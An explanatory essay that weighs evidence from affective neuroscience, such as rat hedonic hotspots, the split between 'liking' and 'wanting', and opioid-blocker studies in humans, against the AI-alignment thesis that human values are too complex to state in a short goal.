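# Is Human Value Simple or Complex? The Evidence from Affective Neuroscience

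## What it would mean for human value to be simple

Affective neuroscience is the study of how brains produce feelings such as pleasure, fear and disgust. Its researchers stimulate, damage and record from the brains of animals, scan people's brains, and ask people what they feel. Some of their disagreements are much older than the field. One is whether a good meal, an evening with an old friend and following a mathematical proof all give us the same thing in different amounts, or whether we only use the same word, "pleasure", for what they give us.

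Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, gave a simple account of human value. He opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by claiming that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* separates two doctrines in that passage. Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure or pain motivates us. Ethical hedonism is the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has negative value. Whether human value is simple now matters in practice because anyone specifying a goal for a powerful AI system would want to know whether a short statement, such as "more pleasure, less suffering", can capture what people value.

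### Three claims behind one phrase

Much of the debate runs under the phrase "common currency", which covers at least two ideas. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, use it for a network of brain regions that food, sex, drugs, music and loved ones all activate. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, uses it for a scale on which people compare their options. Neither idea is Bentham's ethical doctrine, so three claims need separate names:

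- **Shared pleasure mechanism:** the same brain system produces different pleasures.
- **Single scale for choice:** the brain compares options by converting them into one quantity.
- **Single ultimate good:** only one thing, such as pleasure, is worth having for its own sake.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the same small circuit produces a woman's pleasure in soup, in company and in mathematical proofs. She visits her friend every Sunday because she promised to, and she chooses the rest of her week by similar rules, without weighing her options against each other. Suppose also that her friend's affection is valuable in itself and would remain so if she stopped enjoying it. Then only the claim about a shared pleasure mechanism is true of her.

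For a single scale without the rest, take the agents of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. In Sripada's description, such an agent has a reward function that picks out its intrinsic aims, nourishment and safety for instance, and gives each a weight. In the simplest case it values an option by adding up:

V(option) = w₁ × expected nourishment + w₂ × expected safety + …

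An agent can rate every option on one scale and still have several aims, such as eating and being safe. Using one scale doesn't require those aims to produce the same feeling, or any feeling. A person could also rate options this way while having separate pleasure circuits for food and for company, in a world where several things really are worth having.

Suppose ethical hedonists are right that only pleasure is worth having. The brain might still produce the pleasure of soup and the pleasure of a proof in separate places, with no parts in common, and people might still choose by habit. An ethical hedonist would have to say that such people often choose badly, but that is consistent with hedonism. Addiction looks like a real case of people choosing what doesn't give them pleasure. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, the pull of a drug can stay extremely strong long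 after the drug has stopped giving pleasure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes monists, who believe in one ultimate value, from pluralists, who believe in several that do not reduce to each other. Brain measurements alone cannot settle this dispute, because they show what happens in people, and the dispute is about what is worth having.

The single scale for choice has the most exact definition of the three. Sripada requires the scale to carry magnitudes, which is a stronger requirement than ranking the options. A ranking shows only that someone prefers soup to bread and bread to crackers. With magnitudes, we can also say by how much, and so ask whether bread and crackers together outweigh the soup. Sripada accepts that the claim is false in any domain where people choose by rank alone or by rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Sripada also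 allows a version in which the scale operates only while a person learns which actions bring reward, and need not play any part when they decide. This claim is weaker, and harder to test with recordings of brain activity during a choice.

Other psychologists think that even ordinary choices lack such a scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, describe a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no further quantity called "academic quality" on which 22 points of h-index either outweigh or fail to outweigh 3 points of teaching. They say a committee that sees only this pair must pick one "covering value", research or teaching,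 and judge by that. Both sides agree that people manage to make such choices, but they disagree about how.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

The complexity-of-value thesis, a major theme in the writings of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that any full description of human values would have to be long. *Complexity of Value*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, briefly defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

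The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them too. A record of a million coin tosses, however, almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. An object is therefore simple in this sense if a short program generates it, even if the object is long or looks disordered.

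Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten digits. No general procedure computes K, so although finding a short program shows that a string is simple, failing to find one shows little.

Specifying human values roughly means specifying a rule that takes in a possible future and returns how good it is. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates the thesis that human value is complex with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes pleasure, friendship, knowledge, beauty, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." According to this thesis, a page of code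 can't capture what is on the list.

Arbital's statement of the thesis has qualifications that people often drop. The thesis concerns goals that someone writes into an AI directly, such as "maximise happiness" with a fixed test for happiness. It does not rule out a short instruction to learn what people value, which Arbital calls a "meta" solution. For human value to count as simple, its description must be short, and people must be able to find it and use it acceptably, so the thesis is not purely about Kolmogorov complexity. A very small program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up. Arbital sets such programs aside because they would need far too much computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings.

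A companion idea, the fragility of value, is that a goal that nearly matches human values would not lead to a nearly as good outcome. LessWrong compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. The complexity-of-value thesis combines the two ideas into the claim that no short description of what humans value would be safe to use as an AI's goal.

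None of the three claims about pleasure, choice and worth settles whether human value is simple. People could compare every option on a single scale and still value a very long list of things, just as a supermarket prices tens of thousands of products in one currency. Pluralism does not guarantee complexity either, since somebody might hold that exactly two things matter and define both in a paragraph. Even a single ultimate good would make value simple only if that good were easy to define. In an Arbital example, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which suggests first a universe full of tiny programs receiving high rewards, and then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. The complexity thesis would fail if only part of what people care about were morally relevant and that part were small enough to state, which LessWrong concedes is possible.

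### Feeling, pull and learning

Psychologists use *affect* to mean feeling in the broad sense, whether pleasant or unpleasant, calm or stirred up. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a state or stimulus is, with delight positive and nausea negative. *Salience* is how much something stands out, whether it is good or bad, so winning a lottery and finding a snake in the bed are far apart in valence but close in salience. *Arousal* is how stirred up a person is. *Affect, desire and interpretation* places excited anticipation at high arousal and positive valence, anxiety at high arousal and negative valence, relaxed happiness at low arousal and positive valence, and depression at low arousal and negative valence. Researchers dispute whether these two dimensions are enough, and *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* cites theories with as many as 27.

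Reward also has parts, which Berridge and Kringelbach call 'liking', 'wanting' and learning. 'Liking' is a measurable pleasure reaction in the brain or behaviour, whether or not it is consciously felt. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and rats make comparable tongue movements. 'Wanting' is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. *Measuring anhedonia* explains that researchers measure 'wanting' in animals by how hard an animal will work for a reward or how strongly a cue attracts it. Learning covers the associations and expectations that experience leaves behind. For example, 'wanting' draws you into a bakery when you smell bread, 'liking' is your pleasure reaction when you eat it, and learning is why you remember where the bakery is the following week.

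The three usually go together, which is why everyday language can use one word for both wanting and enjoying. But they have partly different brain mechanisms, and an experimenter can change one without the others. This makes it hard to infer people's pleasures from their choices, because a choice may reflect wanting more than enjoyment. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, asks why an animal would have both 'wanting' and 'liking', and suggests that 'liking' is an early, provisional estimate of a thing's long-run worth, which later information can cancel. On this account, a sweet taste is an early sign that a food is good for the animal, available before digestion provides better evidence. If Dayan is right, 'liking' helps an animal learn what is good for it but is not what the animal ultimately maximises.

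Three brain structures appear in most of the experiments. The nucleus accumbens is a small structure deep in the front of the brain and a major target of the cells that release dopamine. The ventral pallidum lies close behind it and receives much of its output. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, where activity often rises and falls with how pleasant or valuable something is.

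### What the rival theories predict

Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach are the best-known advocates of a shared pleasure mechanism. They expect scans of people enjoying food, music or company to show activity in largely the same regions. They also expect discoveries about one pleasure to carry over to others, so a brain site that increases a rat's 'liking' for sugar would be a good place to look for the source of other pleasures. They admit that finer methods might still find cells that serve just one kind of reward.

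Neuroeconomists, who study the brain with ideas from economics, mostly defend the single scale for choice. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) propose that the brain gives each option a subjective value, which reduces a decision with many dimensions to one. Experimenters infer subjective value from choices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as readily as three drops of apple, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. The theory predicts that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) track the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it is, that others respond to an offer in the same way whatever the alternative, and that disturbing the OFC will disturb choices. Walasek and Brown, who reject a universal scale, expect people to reverse their preferences when the context changes, and they cite the reversals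 that experimenters keep finding as evidence for their view.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp instead proposed seven basic emotional systems deep in the mammalian brain. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) predicts that electrically stimulating the right spot will produce a whole pattern of emotional behaviour, such as rage or fear, and that the pattern will be similar in rats, cats and primates. He also predicts that animals will work to turn the stimulation on or off, depending on the system. Since play and lust are separate systems, pleasure might have several sources.

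Constructionists, including the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell, think that people assemble emotions from general ingredients. One of these is core affect, the ever-present feeling that valence and arousal describe. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett co-wrote, sets out eight predictions to test on people recalling events that had made them angry, sad or happy. If each basic emotion has its own inherited circuit, two episodes of anger should look more alike in a brain scan than an episode of anger and one of sadness. Constructionists expect different emotions to overlap heavily, and each emotion to vary a good deal between people and between occasions.

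Overlap in brain scans is therefore weak evidence for choosing between some of these rival views, because Berridge and Kringelbach predict it for pleasures and constructionists predict it for emotions. They differ more sharply over small sites, since Berridge and Kringelbach expect a cubic millimetre of rat brain to reliably increase 'liking', while constructionists expect different sets of neurons to produce the same emotion on different occasions. Both could be right if core affect depends on a few small sites and the named emotions do not.

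### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

Activity at a brain site can *correlate* with pleasure, stimulating the site can be *sufficient* to increase pleasure, and the site can be *necessary* for pleasure, so that damaging the site removes pleasure. A site may pass one of these tests and fail the others. In a heated house, for example, the number on the thermostat rises and falls with the warmth of the room, but unplugging the display doesn't make the room colder. A fan heater is sufficient to make the room warmer, though the house normally does without it. The boiler is necessary, because the room goes cold when it is shut off.

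Brain imaging supplies correlations. A region may be active during a pleasure because it produces the pleasure, or because it handles the accompanying memory, attention or decisions. According to Berridge and Kringelbach, the best correlational test keeps the stimulus the same and changes how pleasant it is. People eat one food until they are tired of it, and the experimenter checks whether activity falls along with the enjoyment. Activity in one part of the OFC does fall, so that part is not merely registering sweetness. The test still doesn't show whether the activity causes the enjoyment. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out another problem, which is that better rewards also attract more attention. Researchers therefore can't separate value from salience using rewards alone. They also need punishments, which are salient but bad.

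Stimulating a brain site tests what activity there is sufficient to produce. In the hedonic hotspots of the rat brain, small sites where the right chemical increases 'liking', stimulation amplifies the reaction to sugar already on the tongue. This does not show that a hotspot can create pleasure on its own, or that an ordinary pleasure depends on it.

Damaging or temporarily silencing a brain area tests whether a function depends on it. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because other tissue may take over the function. Berridge and Kringelbach suspect this happens in the nucleus accumbens, where briefly silencing one area makes rats react to sweetness with 'disgust' but permanent damage does not. A negative result can also mean that the silencing failed. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) checked for this in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic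 choice*. Silencing the medial OFC of rats did not change their choices between goods, but the same silencing disrupted the same rats' performance on another task already known to depend on that region.

Two years later Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the lateral orbital area in mice that were choosing between juices. The choices became erratic, and the relative value of the juices fluctuated. This study differs from Gardner's in both species and brain area. The difference in area cannot fully explain the conflicting results, however, because Gardner's group had earlier silenced the lateral OFC in rats, also without effect.

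## Experiments on pleasure in animal brains

Most experiments that stimulate, silence or damage pleasure sites use rats, which can't report how much they enjoy their food. The amount a rat eats isn't a reliable measure of pleasure either, because it may eat more out of 'wanting' alone. Researchers therefore needed a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on the animal pursuing anything.

### Reading 'liking' from a rat's face

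Researchers settled on the face as the sign of pleasure. In the 1970s Steiner recorded how newborn babies react to tastes, and Grill and Norgren adapted the method for rats. Morales (2024), in *Dissociable Mesocorticolimbic Contributions to Pleasure and Motivation*, describes the current version, the taste reactivity test. A surgeon implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's cheek. Once the rat has recovered, a pump pushes a millilitre of sugar water through the tube over one minute, while a camera films the rat's mouth in a mirror beneath a transparent floor. A scorer then watches the film in slow motion, often frame by frame, and counts the reactions. Rhythmic or sideways tongue movements and paw licking count as 'liking'. Gaping, shaking the head, flailing the forelimbs, washing the face and rubbing the chin count as 'disgust'. Since a rat may lick its paws for half a minute but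 gapes in an instant, the scorer counts every five seconds of paw licking as one reaction and every gape as one.

Several findings suggest that these movements track how pleasant a taste is. Sugar, saccharin and fat taste different, but rats react to all of them with the same tongue movements. The reaction to a single taste also changes with the rat's needs and experience. Rats usually show 'disgust' at water as salty as the sea, but when their bodies are short of sodium they mostly show 'liking'. If an experimenter gives a rat saccharin and then a drug that makes it ill, the rat gapes the next time it tastes saccharin. The pump delivers the taste, so the rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything, which keeps 'wanting' out of the measurement.

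However, a rat can make these movements with very little of its brain. If a surgeon disconnects the brainstem from the forebrain, the rat still shows 'liking' for sugar and 'disgust' at bitter quinine. Babies born without a working forebrain do the same. So the movements can occur where there may be no conscious pleasure. The forebrain does adjust them in an intact rat, since after the cut a rat can't learn to gape at a taste that made it ill, and hunger no longer increases its 'liking' for sugar. Also, if a drug doubles the number of tongue movements, that is good evidence that 'liking' has increased, but not that the rat enjoys the sugar twice as much.

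### Hotspots and coldspots

Pecina and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell*, used the test to find out where opioids increase pleasure. They injected tiny amounts of DAMGO, a drug that stimulates the same receptor as morphine, at many points in the medial shell, a part of the nucleus accumbens. Injections throughout the medial shell made the rats eat more, but only those in a "hedonic hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, near the front and top, increased 'liking' for sugar. There is also a "coldspot" towards the back, where opioids cut 'liking' reactions to about half but still made rats eat more, according to Berridge and Kringelbach.

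The hotspot takes up only about a tenth of the accumbens. Researchers judge how far an injection reaches by looking around the needle's tip for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. If hotspots scale with brain size, a human one would be about a cubic centimetre.

Later studies found more hotspots. Castro and Berridge (2017), in *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula*, mapped two in the cortex, one in the OFC and one in the insula, a region that handles taste and signals from the body. Both are several times larger than the hotspot in the accumbens. Drugs that work in the hotspots include orexin, a brain chemical involved in hunger and wakefulness, and endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals.

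| Hotspot in the rat brain | Approximate size | What increases 'liking' there | Where 'liking' falls instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front and top of the medial shell | 1 mm³ | Opioids, orexin, endocannabinoids | Back of the medial shell |
| Ventral pallidum, back half | 0.8 mm³ | Opioids, orexin | Front of the pallidum |
| OFC, front and near the midline | 8 mm³ | Opioids, orexin | A strip of 18 mm³ between the two cortical hotspots |
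| Insula, far back | 6 mm³ | Opioids, orexin | The same strip |

Another site is in the parabrachial nucleus of the brainstem, where a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) increases 'liking'. In 2024 Morales added a site in the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. Researchers have found more sites as they have looked in new places, so if pleasures do share a mechanism, it is scattered across the brain.

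Experiments on the accumbens and the pallidum suggest that their hotspots work together. Stimulating either hotspot activates neurons in the other. Berridge and Kringelbach report that stimulating opioid receptors in one hotspot doesn't increase 'liking' when researchers block those in the other, whichever one they block. Both hotspots apparently have to take part. If they were independent sources of pleasure, stimulating one would increase 'liking' even with the other blocked. Stimulating the pallidum would also work with the accumbens blocked if the accumbens just passed a signal down to it. Researchers don't know how the hotspots communicate, and there may be no direct connection between them.

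### Two tests of the map in 2026

If the hotspots form a network, stimulating a new one should activate the ones already known. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, looked for a hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain that adjoins the accumbens and receives signals about smell. The taste tests used 26 rats, 13 with injection tubes in the inner part of the tubercle and 13 with tubes aimed at the outer part. One of the outer tubes missed, which left 12 rats in that group. Each rat received DAMGO, orexin, muscimol (a drug that quietens neurons) and a drug-free fluid on different days. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, it was given 1% sugar water for one minute, a solution weak enough that its reactions had room to increase.

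In the inner part, all three drugs increased 'liking' reactions, to 173% of the drug-free level for DAMGO, 183% for orexin and 198% for muscimol. DAMGO and orexin also reduced the occasional 'disgust' reactions, to 36% and 49%. In the outer part, DAMGO lowered 'liking' to 61%, and the other two drugs had no detectable effect. The evidence for this coldspot is weaker than for the hotspot. An overall test found no significant difference among the four injections there (p = 0.21), and only the direct comparison between DAMGO and the drug-free fluid was significant. Murata and Berridge also mention increased 'disgust' at the outer sites in their abstract, but the change they measured was not significant. They tried only one dose of each drug, because repeated injections damage the tissue.

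Before the sugar arrived, the drugs produced no 'liking' movements, so this hotspot too only amplified a reaction to a taste.

To test for a network, Murata and Berridge gave another twelve rats either DAMGO or the drug-free fluid in the inner tubercle and then counted Fos in 22 brain regions. Fos rose in the pallidal and OFC hotspots, as they had predicted, but not detectably in the accumbens hotspot. Testing 22 regions at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The pallidum and OFC results were no longer significant after the correction, with q-values of 0.16 and 0.198. Roughly, if you accepted every result at least that strong, you would expect 16% to 20% of them to be false. Only the front of the ventral tegmental area, which supplies the accumbens with dopamine, passed the correction. The case for a network therefore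 still rests mainly on the earlier blocking experiments.

The other test in 2026 addressed the more basic worry that hotspots might be an artefact of injecting drugs. Morales and Berridge (2026) repeated the cortical mapping with optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons and laser light from an implanted optical fibre makes those neurons fire. Stimulating either the OFC or the insula hotspot doubled 'liking' reactions to sugar, and stimulating the strip between them reduced the reactions. The resulting map is nearly the same as the one from drug injections.

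Morales's dissertation reports an earlier version of the study, with 88 rats. In 23 rats with fibres in the OFC hotspot, the average count of 'liking' reactions to weak sugar water rose from 8.8 to 16.5 when the laser was on. In ten rats with fibres in the insula hotspot, it rose from 8.2 to 19.4, and in the strip between the hotspots it fell from 17.1 to 9.3. The laser made no difference to sugar 'liking' in rats whose virus lacked the light-sensitive gene, so heat from the laser doesn't explain the result. The laser produced no detectable facial reactions without a taste in the mouth, and neither did the drugs in the olfactory tubercle.

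The insula results are less certain than those from the OFC. Repeated stimulation at the back of the insula caused seizures in 50% to 80% of rats, so Morales had to limit the testing there. Other laboratories have also found nearly the reverse pattern in mice, with positive reactions from the front of the insula and 'disgust' or avoidance from further back. Morales suggests that some of those studies measured licking at a spout, which involves 'wanting', and that others stimulated what would count as the middle of the insula in a rat. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they don't yet establish which parts of the insula produce which reactions.

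It is also unclear how hotspots work. DAMGO generally quietens neurons, while the laser makes them fire, yet both increase 'liking' at the same sites. One possible explanation is that DAMGO quietens neurons that inhibit others. Researchers know much more about where to stimulate than about how the stimulation affects the tissue.

### Dopamine changes 'wanting' but not 'liking'

In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine turns sensations into pleasure, an idea he had given up by the mid-1990s. Berridge and Terry Robinson tested whether rats would stop 'liking' sugar without dopamine. They destroyed dopamine neurons until only about 1% of the normal dopamine remained, and the rats' 'liking' reactions to sugar were intact. Adding dopamine doesn't increase the reactions either. Mutant mice with extra dopamine run faster towards a sugar reward, and rats injected with amphetamine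 in the accumbens work harder for sugar when they see a cue for it. But the animals' faces show no more 'liking' when the sugar comes. This holds even inside the accumbens hotspot, where opioids do increase 'liking'.

The evidence for "pleasure centres" has a similar problem. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to switch on electrodes in certain parts of their brains, sometimes ignoring food when they were hungry, so the current seemed to feel good. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later stimulated one of these sites, the lateral hypothalamus, while filming the rats' reactions to sugar. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but it did not increase 'liking', and if anything they showed more 'disgust'. This means the extra eating wasn't caused by the food tasting better, though the current itself may still have felt pleasant.

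Morales describes a more extreme case, in which researchers in Berridge's laboratory stimulated part of the amygdala with a laser whenever a rat touched a rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats kept going back to the rod. But when Morales stimulated the same part of the amygdala during taste tests, 'liking' for sugar didn't change. So the rats' return to the rod doesn't show that they enjoyed the shocks.

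The optogenetic study of the cortex found a milder version of the same thing. Rats could turn on the laser for one second by touching an empty spout. Only 9% of those with fibres in the OFC hotspot did so more than 50 times in half an hour, compared with 56% of those with fibres in the OFC part of the coldspot strip. Many rats therefore worked hard for stimulation that made them 'like' sugar less. But measures of 'wanting' don't always agree. When rats could get the laser by staying in one chamber, stimulating the strip as a whole didn't reliably attract them.

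Much of the older evidence for a general reward system came from studies of dopamine and of what animals will work for. This evidence may well point to a common system for 'wanting', but it can't show that different pleasures have a common source. The useful experiments for that question measure 'liking' separately from 'wanting', and there are far fewer of them.

### When sugar becomes disgusting

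Most hotspots are not necessary for ordinary 'liking'. Rats with damage to the accumbens or the OFC still 'like' sugar. Morales used a different light-sensitive protein to silence the OFC hotspot in seven rats, and their average count barely changed, from 14.4 to 14.6. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, found something similar with drugs. An endocannabinoid in the accumbens hotspot increased 'liking', and adding naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled the increase. But the same dose of naloxone alone didn't change 'liking', so the rats' ordinary enjoyment of sugar apparently didn't depend on opioids there.

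The ventral pallidum is the exception. After damage to its hotspot, rats gape and shake their heads at sugar as if it were bitter, sometimes for weeks. Researchers in the 1960s saw the same reaction after damaging the lateral hypothalamus, but their large lesions usually reached the pallidum as well. Researchers later used more precise lesions to trace the effect to the pallidum. Temporarily silencing the hotspot with drugs also causes 'disgust' for hours. Morales got the same result by silencing neurons there with light. Silencing the front of the pallidum made rats eat less but didn't change their facial reactions.

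Experiments with larger cuts make it less likely that pleasure comes from the pallidum. Rats that have lost the pallidum and the whole upper part of the forebrain, but still have a hypothalamus and thalamus, show the same intense 'disgust'. But when a lower cut also removes the influence of the hypothalamus and thalamus, rats react positively to sugar again. If the pallidum were the source of 'liking', removing more of the brain could hardly bring it back. Berridge and Kringelbach think that the pallidum normally suppresses circuits for 'disgust' elsewhere in the forebrain, and that damage to the pallidum releases them. In an otherwise intact brain, the pallidum would then be necessary for sugar to be pleasant, but at least partly because it suppresses disgust.

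### A keyboard for desire and dread

Other experiments in the accumbens shell, described by Berridge and Kringelbach, suggest that one small site can have more than one job. Researchers quieten neurons there with muscimol, or with DNQX, which blocks the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Either drug makes rats eat more than twice their normal amount when given near the front of the shell, and makes them afraid when given near the back. Frightened rats that are normally tame give distress calls when someone touches them, try to leap away and bite at the hand. Left alone, they push bedding towards the shiny corners of the cage, which is how wild rodents defend themselves against rattlesnakes. When the drug is given at sites in between, the same rat may both eat heavily and act afraid within an hour. Berridge and Kringelbach compare the shell to a piano keyboard, with desire at one end, dread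 at the other and many mixtures between them.

An animal's surroundings can change which parts of the shell produce desire and which produce dread. In a dark, quiet room that smells and sounds like home, DNQX produces eating across most of the shell, and fear only at the far back. Under bright lights and loud rock music, the fear zone spreads forward until only the front tip still produces eating. Many sites in the middle switch completely from causing desire to causing dread. The chemistry changes too, because dread requires dopamine to act on both D1 and D2 receptors, whereas desire requires only D1. Surroundings have less effect on the pattern that muscimol produces.

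These results count against a fixed pleasure centre in one sense, because a site's location isn't always enough to predict whether stimulating it will have a good or a bad effect, which is closer to what constructionists expect. But the retuning experiments measured eating and fearful behaviour, which belong with 'wanting' and its opposite. They didn't show that the opioid hotspot for 'liking' moves when music is played. The hotspot may stay in place while the motivations around it are flexible.

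An independent laboratory in Zurich has confirmed part of the pattern in mice. Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, studied neurons with D1 receptors. While well-fed mice drank condensed milk, these neurons became less active at the front of the medial shell and briefly more active at the back. Activating the neurons at the front reduced licking in all 13 mice. The average effect of activating those at the back was not significant.

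Foot shocks, by contrast, excited neurons at both the front and the back, and mice avoided a chamber where a laser stimulated either group. Marinescu and colleagues note that this differs from the earlier drug studies, in which aversive behaviour came from the back. The findings don't directly contradict each other, since the laser made one type of neuron fire and the drugs quietened many types. Still, the desire end of the keyboard now has independent support, but the dread end does not. Marinescu and colleagues counted licks at a spout, so their "hotspot" is a hotspot for eating, not necessarily for 'liking'.

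### From sugar to friendship and music

Nearly all the animal experiments measure rats' reactions to sweet taste, so they don't test Berridge and Kringelbach's expectation that findings about food carry over to other pleasures. Berridge co-wrote or supervised all the studies that mapped the hotspots for 'liking'.

Hotspots may matter for more than taste. Rats come to prefer a place where they have received an opioid in the accumbens hotspot, but not one where the injection went elsewhere in the medial shell. So the drug can make something other than sugar attractive. However, a preference for a place reflects learning and 'wanting' as well as any pleasure, and animals will work to get opioids. The finding is also far from showing that hotspots are involved in pleasures like friendship.

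To extend the claim to company, researchers would first need a measure of social 'liking' that doesn't rely on approach or choice. The high-pitched chirps that rats make when they play are one candidate, but rats also make them when they expect a reward, so the chirps may partly track 'wanting'. With a good measure, researchers could inject an opioid into the accumbens hotspot during play and see whether this increased 'liking' for play, and whether an injection a millimetre away did not. They could also silence the pallidal hotspot to see whether play became unpleasant. If both worked, the claim that pleasures share a mechanism would be much stronger. Finding a site that increased 'liking' for play but not for sugar would cast serious doubt on it.

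A cubic millimetre of brain contains many thousands of neurons, so even if the experiment succeeded, the pleasures of sugar and company could still depend on separate cells lying side by side. Researchers could check by marking the neurons that respond to sugar and silencing only those during play.

Hotspots amplify pleasure, so even a hotspot common to all pleasures would not explain why people like some things and not others. It could make a friend's company more enjoyable, for example, without explaining why the friend's company is enjoyable and a stranger's is not. The things people like might therefore be just as varied even if all pleasures shared a mechanism.

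Music is harder still to study, since rats have no known equivalent of enjoying a symphony. The evidence has to come from people, and researchers can't inject opioids into a cubic millimetre of a volunteer's brain. They can give people drugs that act on opioid receptors throughout the brain. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone and showed them erotic pictures.

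## Drugs, brain damage and electrodes in humans

### Erotic pictures and money

Naloxone given this way can show whether a pleasure depends on opioids at all, but not which site matters. Buchel and colleagues tested 21 heterosexual men on two days, once with naloxone and once with a placebo. On each trial, a cue showed what the man could win: a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, a picture of a naked woman, a small sum of money or a larger one. He then had to press a button while a target was briefly on the screen, and the researchers set the timing so that he succeeded about two times in three. If he pressed in time, he saw the erotic picture or a picture of the money for 1.5 seconds and rated how pleasant that was. If he missed, he saw a scrambled image and rated his frustration.

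Money is a useful comparison because a picture of it represents a reward the man will get later, whereas the erotic picture is itself the reward. The delay between cue and picture also separates anticipation, when 'wanting' should dominate, from delivery, when 'liking' should dominate. If opioids produce the pleasure itself, naloxone should mainly affect the response to the erotic pictures, and only once they appear.

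The brain scans fitted this prediction. When participants saw the pictures, naloxone reduced the extra activity that nude pictures produced compared with swimsuit pictures, significantly so in the ventral striatum (the region that includes the nucleus accumbens), the amygdala, the medial prefrontal cortex and the right lateral orbitofrontal cortex. The drug had no significant effect on the brain's response when participants received money or anticipated erotic pictures.

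The men's ratings are less clear. They enjoyed the nude pictures less on naloxone (p < 0.001). According to the abstract, naloxone reduced pleasure in erotic pictures more than in money, but in the ratings this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). It did so even on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. Naloxone also made the men less frustrated when they missed a nude picture. This may be because the pictures had become less enjoyable or because the men wanted them less, in which case the drug affected more than 'liking'. In an earlier study, people looked at pleasant pictures, some of them erotic, without having to earn them, and naloxone didn't change their ratings.

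### Music, food and company

The results for other pleasures are mixed. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, gave people naltrexone, a drug closely related to naloxone, and played them their favourite music. The listeners rated their pleasure with a slider, and the average rating fell by about half a point out of ten. Sensors on their faces recorded less activity in both the muscle used for smiling and the one used for frowning, so the drug may have reduced emotion in general. Side effects could also have contributed. Four of the 21 people who enrolled withdrew after bad reactions to naltrexone, although mood questionnaires showed no effect of the drug on those who stayed.

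In *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2023) gave each volunteer naltrexone, a placebo and oxycodone in separate sessions. Oxycodone is a painkiller that stimulates the opioid receptors that naltrexone blocks. Neither drug changed how much pleasure people reported, how often they felt chills or how much they offered to pay for songs. But the skin's electrical response to sweating, a measure of arousal, was stronger at moments of high pleasure after oxycodone than after naltrexone. The same happened when the volunteers won money. Similarly, Laeng and colleagues had earlier found in 49 people that naltrexone reduced the widening of their pupils during chills but didn't change their pleasure ratings.

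Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) ran the closest human equivalent of the rat experiments, reported in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*. They recorded the faces of people drinking chocolate milk or having their forearms gently stroked, rewards the people earned by squeezing a handle. On naltrexone, people squeezed about 8% less hard for milk than on placebo, but they rated both rewards just as highly. On placebo, people smiled more at the rewards they liked more, and on naltrexone this pattern reversed. The abstract presents the change in smiling as a finding. It was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), though a Bayesian analysis supported it.

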